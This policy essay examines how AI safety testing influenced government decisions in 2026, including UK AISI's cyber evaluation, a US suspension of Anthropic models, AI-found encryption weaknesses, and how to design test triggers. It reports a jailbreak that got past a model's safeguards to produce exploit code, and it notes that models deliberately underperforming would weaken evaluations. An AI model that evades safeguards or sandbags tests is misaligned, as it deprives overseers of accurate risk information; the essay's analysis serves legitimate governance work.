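*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has more than 30 writers, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Outside specialists review the early drafts. A combined draft then goes to a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers decide which comments to accept, so no government has a veto. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the UN climate panel's reports line by line, which gives them a stake in the text but lets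 them weaken it.

UK AISI provides much of the secretariat, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are among the reviewers. The report makes no policy recommendations. The second edition concentrates on risks at the frontier and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the first edition covered.

Bengio and colleagues list the gaps in the evidence for each subject. They give ranges for estimates and report both views when forecasters disagree. They estimate that the efficiency of training methods improves about threefold each year, but say the figure could be anywhere from twofold to sixfold. In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that AI would soon make six years' worth of recent progress in two years, while forecasters with a strong general record gave 8%.

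The OECD has four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. All four are presented as plausible, without probabilities. Officials can use them to check whether a policy would make sense in each scenario, but not to calculate whether acting now is worth the cost.

The report also goes out of date quickly. It covers evidence published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Two months after the report came out, UK AISI tested a model that sometimes finished a simulated attack an expert would need about 20 hours to complete. The report is more useful for decisions that take years, such as what a new regulator should cover, than for deciding what to tell hospitals this month.

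### Britain's response to Mythos Preview

Officials often act soon after a test for reasons unrelated to it. The best evidence that a test influenced a decision is a document in which the official who made the decision cites the result, though the official might have decided the same way without it.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking tasks. The version UK AISI tested at the time finished The Last Ones, a simulated company network, in three of ten attempts. A later version finished it twice as often.

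Eight days after the announcement, two British ministers cited UK AISI's test and its estimate of the doubling rate in a letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They asked boards to discuss cyber risk regularly, get a government-backed security certificate called Cyber Essentials, and follow the advice of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The Record reported that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, published a companion post. A week later Ofcom, the communications regulator, cited the same test in a letter to operators of essential services.

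The influence of UK AISI's testing on the advice is much less clear. Kendall and Jarvis told businesses to take the same basic precautions against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones. Cyber agencies elsewhere also issued warnings. New Zealand's NCSC's *The implications of frontier AI models for cyber defence* refers to Anthropic's own report on the model, and Ireland's NCSC urged organisations to check what equipment they had and prioritise security fixes. British businesses would probably have received similar advice if UK AISI had never tested the model.

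UK AISI provided an independent check on a company that benefits when its model sounds powerful. It also supplied the doubling rate, which takes years of comparable tests to measure.

Some details of the testers' findings changed in the letters. UK AISI had measured the length of self-contained hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time, but Kendall and Jarvis wrote that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling. They gave a doubling time of four months, while UK AISI's May estimate was 4.7 months. Over a year, growth would be eightfold at the first rate and almost sixfold at the second. The ministers may have had a newer figure that included Mythos Preview. They also called the model "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than earlier ones, while Ofcom described it as "incrementally more capable". They left out UK AISI's caveat that its test networks had no active defenders.

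A testing body can prevent some misstatements of its findings by writing a one-sentence version of each finding, that includes the main limitation, for ministers to use. It should also ask to check any letter or speech that quotes its figures.

UK AISI and the NCSC also published a joint post on how defenders can use and prepare for frontier AI. The NCSC has separately advised organisations on using AI to find flaws in their own software. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* reports that the NCSC stressed this works only if organisations have the staff and procedures to deal with what the AI finds. It is unclear whether any particular measurement changed that advice.

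### The US order against Anthropic's models

Three events in the United States in 2026 happened close together, but the evidence that each led to the next is weaker than their timing makes it seem. Mythos Preview alarmed officials in April, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, and the Commerce Department restricted two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 12 June.

The executive order names no model and cites no test result, and CAISI had not published an evaluation of Mythos Preview. The influence of Anthropic, whose model had caused the alarm, is better documented. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes ten weeks of close work with the government, starting in about late April, as officials developed the approach in the order. Concern about delay also played a part. According to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*, Trump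 decided to sign partly because the review period had been cut from 90 days to 30.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was available only to selected partners for defensive work. Before the launch on 9 June, the US government, UK AISI and private groups spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

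Three days after the launch, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

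By Anthropic's account, the government issued the order after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Defense One (2026), citing Axios, also reported that the Commerce Department acted on another company's claim. The tests before launch did not prompt the order.

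Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws and that even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, and outsiders could not compare it with the government's reasoning. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* points out that the government did not publish the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The most likely legal basis was a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence.

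A comparison with older models would have been the most useful evidence. A jailbreak adds to the danger only if it gives attackers something they can't easily get elsewhere. Testers can check this quickly by giving the same task to models already on the market. Anthropic reported its first such comparison on the day of the order.

Testing had a larger role in ending the suspension. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. But if CAISI also found the old safeguards strong, its tests do not explain why the suspension was necessary.

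According to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), the government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 so that there would be time for capability tests. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether the tests affected the decision to allow a general release.

### AI-found weaknesses in encryption

In November and December 2026, governments had to respond to discoveries about encryption that AI companies had made with their models. Some were about newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, and others were about encryption already in wide use.

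On 16 November Anthropic showed several cryptographers results on lattice cryptography, the leading family of quantum-resistant methods. The main result was a new quantum attack on some "structured" lattice problems. Two NIST standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on structured lattices.

Two weeks later, an expert panel concluded in the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack did not break the standards. Used against them, it would need far more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already impractical. The attack mattered because it showed that scaling the standards up in a certain way would add much less security against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. The panel expected the attack to improve. It advised organisations to continue switching to quantum-resistant methods,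 use the highest security level they could support, and make it easy to replace any one method. It also urged NIST to standardise a wider variety of designs. On 3 December, NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed the research and remained confident in its standards.

The discoveries about encryption in current use are still secret. On 2 December the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that companies had disclosed them. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant methods. The Record reported in December that Britain's NCSC, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and also saw no immediate threat. It added that the discovery was separate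 from the published lattice work.

The discoveries' influence on policy is easier to document here than in the response to Mythos Preview, because the American agencies named the companies' discoveries in their warning. But the discoveries changed the speed of the policy more than its direction, since the NSA had already published a timetable for the switch in 2022. They also came from companies rather than government tests. The agencies checked them and decided what to tell the public.

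NIST gave its view of the lattice results 17 days after the cryptographers first saw them. It helped that NIST was already responsible for the standards and the NSA for the sensitive networks. It also helped that experts can check a mathematical proof, whereas officials in June had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Outsiders still can't check the secret discoveries, so they have to trust the agencies' reassurance about current encryption.

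### Triggers and their errors

A trigger lets officials debate a restriction before an emergency. It should specify the test, the result that prompts action, who acts, the deadline, and what would end the restriction. The June order came with no public explanation of what Anthropic had to do to have it lifted.

AI companies wrote many of the existing triggers themselves and can change them. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, many with commitments to add protections once a model reaches a certain capability. Bengio and colleagues found that the frameworks differ in which risks they cover, how they define the thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one.

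After the suspension, Anthropic proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points: how much they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to find. A government could set a response for each level of severity. It should have its own experts set the levels, because developers benefit from a scale that rates most jailbreaks as minor.

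Even a good trigger misclassifies some models. As an invented example, suppose a government tests 1,000 models, of which 100 cross a danger line. If the test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, it misses 10 dangerous models and flags 45 safe ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

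Of the 135 flagged models, 90 are dangerous, so a positive result is right two times in three. Of the 865 cleared models, 10 are dangerous, or about 1%.

These figures depend on how common dangerous models are. If 1% of models were dangerous, about 15% of flagged models would be dangerous. That is a good reason to apply such a trigger only to models near the frontier. The figures also assume that models don't hide their abilities. If deliberate underperformance cut the share of dangerous models caught from 90% to 60%, about 4.5% of cleared models would be dangerous.

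Whether to hold a model back depends on the costs as well. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, H the harm that officials prevent by holding back a dangerous model, and D the cost of holding back a safe one. Holding the model back is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × D

After a positive result, p is two-thirds, so officials should hold the model back if H is more than half of D. After a negative result, p is about 1.2%, so they should allow its release unless H is more than about 85 times D. If the possible harm is that large, the model needs further checks even after passing this test.

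The same costs should determine how strict the test is. Suppose testers lower the score at which they flag a model, and then catch 98% of dangerous models but also flag 20% of safe ones. Suppose also that each wrongly delayed model costs $100 million.

| Version of the test | Dangerous models missed | Safe models delayed | Total cost if each miss costs $1 billion | Total cost if each miss costs $5 billion |
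|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 45 | $14.5 billion | $54.5 billion |
| Stricter | 2 | 180 | $20 billion | $28 billion |

The stricter version is cheaper once a miss costs more than about $1.7 billion, or 17 times as much as a wrongful delay. Governments will rarely know either cost precisely, but writing down a rough range makes them state how much harm they are willing to risk to avoid delay, which a test score alone doesn't show.

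Delay can harm a model's users as well as reduce the company's sales. When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5, it also cut off partners who were using the model for cyber defence. Failing to detect a danger does more harm with an open-weight model, because nobody can recall it, so its test should usually be stricter.

Anthropic made a similar trade-off when it set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. The classifier it added during the suspension stopped the reported technique but also interrupted ordinary coding work more often.

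One way to reduce both kinds of error is to hold a flagged model back briefly while a different team retests it. If the second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent, a second positive result raises the probability of danger from 67% to 97%, and a negative one lowers it to about 17%. In practice the gain would be smaller, since the same flaw could mislead both teams.

### How much evidence action needs

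The calculation assumes that officials will act on a probability, but many people think officials should wait for firmer evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this choice an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm in the meantime.

Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, made a general case for waiting in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), where he argued that people should be free to try new technologies by default and that those who want restrictions should have to show serious harm. In his view, people can imagine endless harms, so a government that regulates imagined harms will block useful products without ever learning what was lost.

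Experience with AI gives this view some support. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared misuse, then released it that November after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. Rules based on early guesses can also become outdated. Several governments set thresholds for the computing power used in training to decide which models need extra oversight. Those thresholds don't count the computing power used when a model runs, and developers now get large improvements by increasing it.

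Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence systematically favours delay. They cite tobacco companies around 1965 and fossil fuel companies around 1985, which called for more research to put off regulation. They also argue that the available evidence is a biased sample of the risks, because AI companies hold much of the data and choose what to release, and because harms that are easy to observe get more study than those that are diffuse or still to come. If a government waits for evidence without requiring anyone to produce it, the companies can influence how long it waits.

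Supporters of waiting can fairly object to using tobacco and fossil fuels as proof. Those examples were chosen after the warnings turned out to be right, other warnings have been false alarms, and a call for more research may be sincere. But the point about who holds the data applies whether or not a particular warning is correct.

The standard of evidence should also depend on the type of harm. Waiting for measured harm is reasonable if the harm is frequent, limited and reversible, as when a customer service chatbot gives wrong answers about refunds. Waiting is a poor rule for biological weapons, because the first measured harm could be an epidemic. Governments have to act on indirect evidence in that case, such as UK AISI's finding that a model greatly improved novices' odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus. But anyone who proposes a costly rule based on such evidence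 has to explain how the laboratory result would lead to harm outside the laboratory.

Some measures need little evidence about AI risks because they are useful however serious those risks turn out to be. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, are sceptical of drastic steps against speculative risks and prefer policies that make society more resilient. The British ministers' advice to install security updates fits this approach, since the updates benefit a business even if UK AISI has overestimated the threat from AI.

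A third position is that early rules should produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for such rules, including registering models, having independent assessors examine them, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Bommasani and colleagues (2025), writing in *Science*, similarly argue that policy should generate evidence as well as rely on it.

In California, expert advice helped break a deadlock over AI regulation. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill wasn't based on an empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in June 2025 they recommended more disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.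 Three months later Newsom signed a transparency law that requires risk summaries and incident reports.

Critics of reporting rules say that small companies find it harder to pay for reporting, and that companies may fill their reports with favourable material. Collecting data can also become a way to postpone a decision. A legislature can limit that risk by stating in the law when it will review the evidence and which results would lead it to tighten or repeal the rules.

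### When nobody uses the findings

Whittlestone and Clark warned in 2021 that a measuring body might have no connection to the officials who make decisions. This disconnect can be hard to see from outside, because the body may still produce good research and attract press coverage.

A report with no named recipient may not be acted on. If a study of AI-assisted fraud is addressed to "policymakers", the interior ministry, the bank regulator and the police can each assume that another will deal with it. Before a test starts, the testing body should write down which official will receive the result and what that person can do about it. UK AISI's directors addressed their letter of November 2026 to the prime minister, so it is at least clear who should reply.

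Another sign is a report that arrives after the decision. Publication dates are a poor guide because officials may see results much earlier. UK AISI made its 4.7-month estimate in February and published it in May, but ministers were already citing the faster pace in mid-April. The testing body should record when each result reached its recipient and when the decision was due. If results are often late, it could first send a rough answer with a wide margin of error, then the full report.

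The most telling sign is that nobody records a response to a finding. AI testing bodies could borrow a remedy from transport safety. When the US National Transportation Safety Board sends a recommendation to the transport secretary, the secretary has 90 days to reply in writing and must give reasons for refusing. Urgent AI findings could have a much shorter deadline. The department could reply that it will act, will not act, or will wait for a specified further result. If the finding is secret, the reply could go to a parliamentary committee whose members are allowed to see classified material.

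To check whether test results influence policy, evaluators can ask officials before a test which results would change their decision, then compare the answers with what the officials decide. Counting how often officials cite the testing body is a weaker check, because a minister can quote a figure to defend a decision already made.
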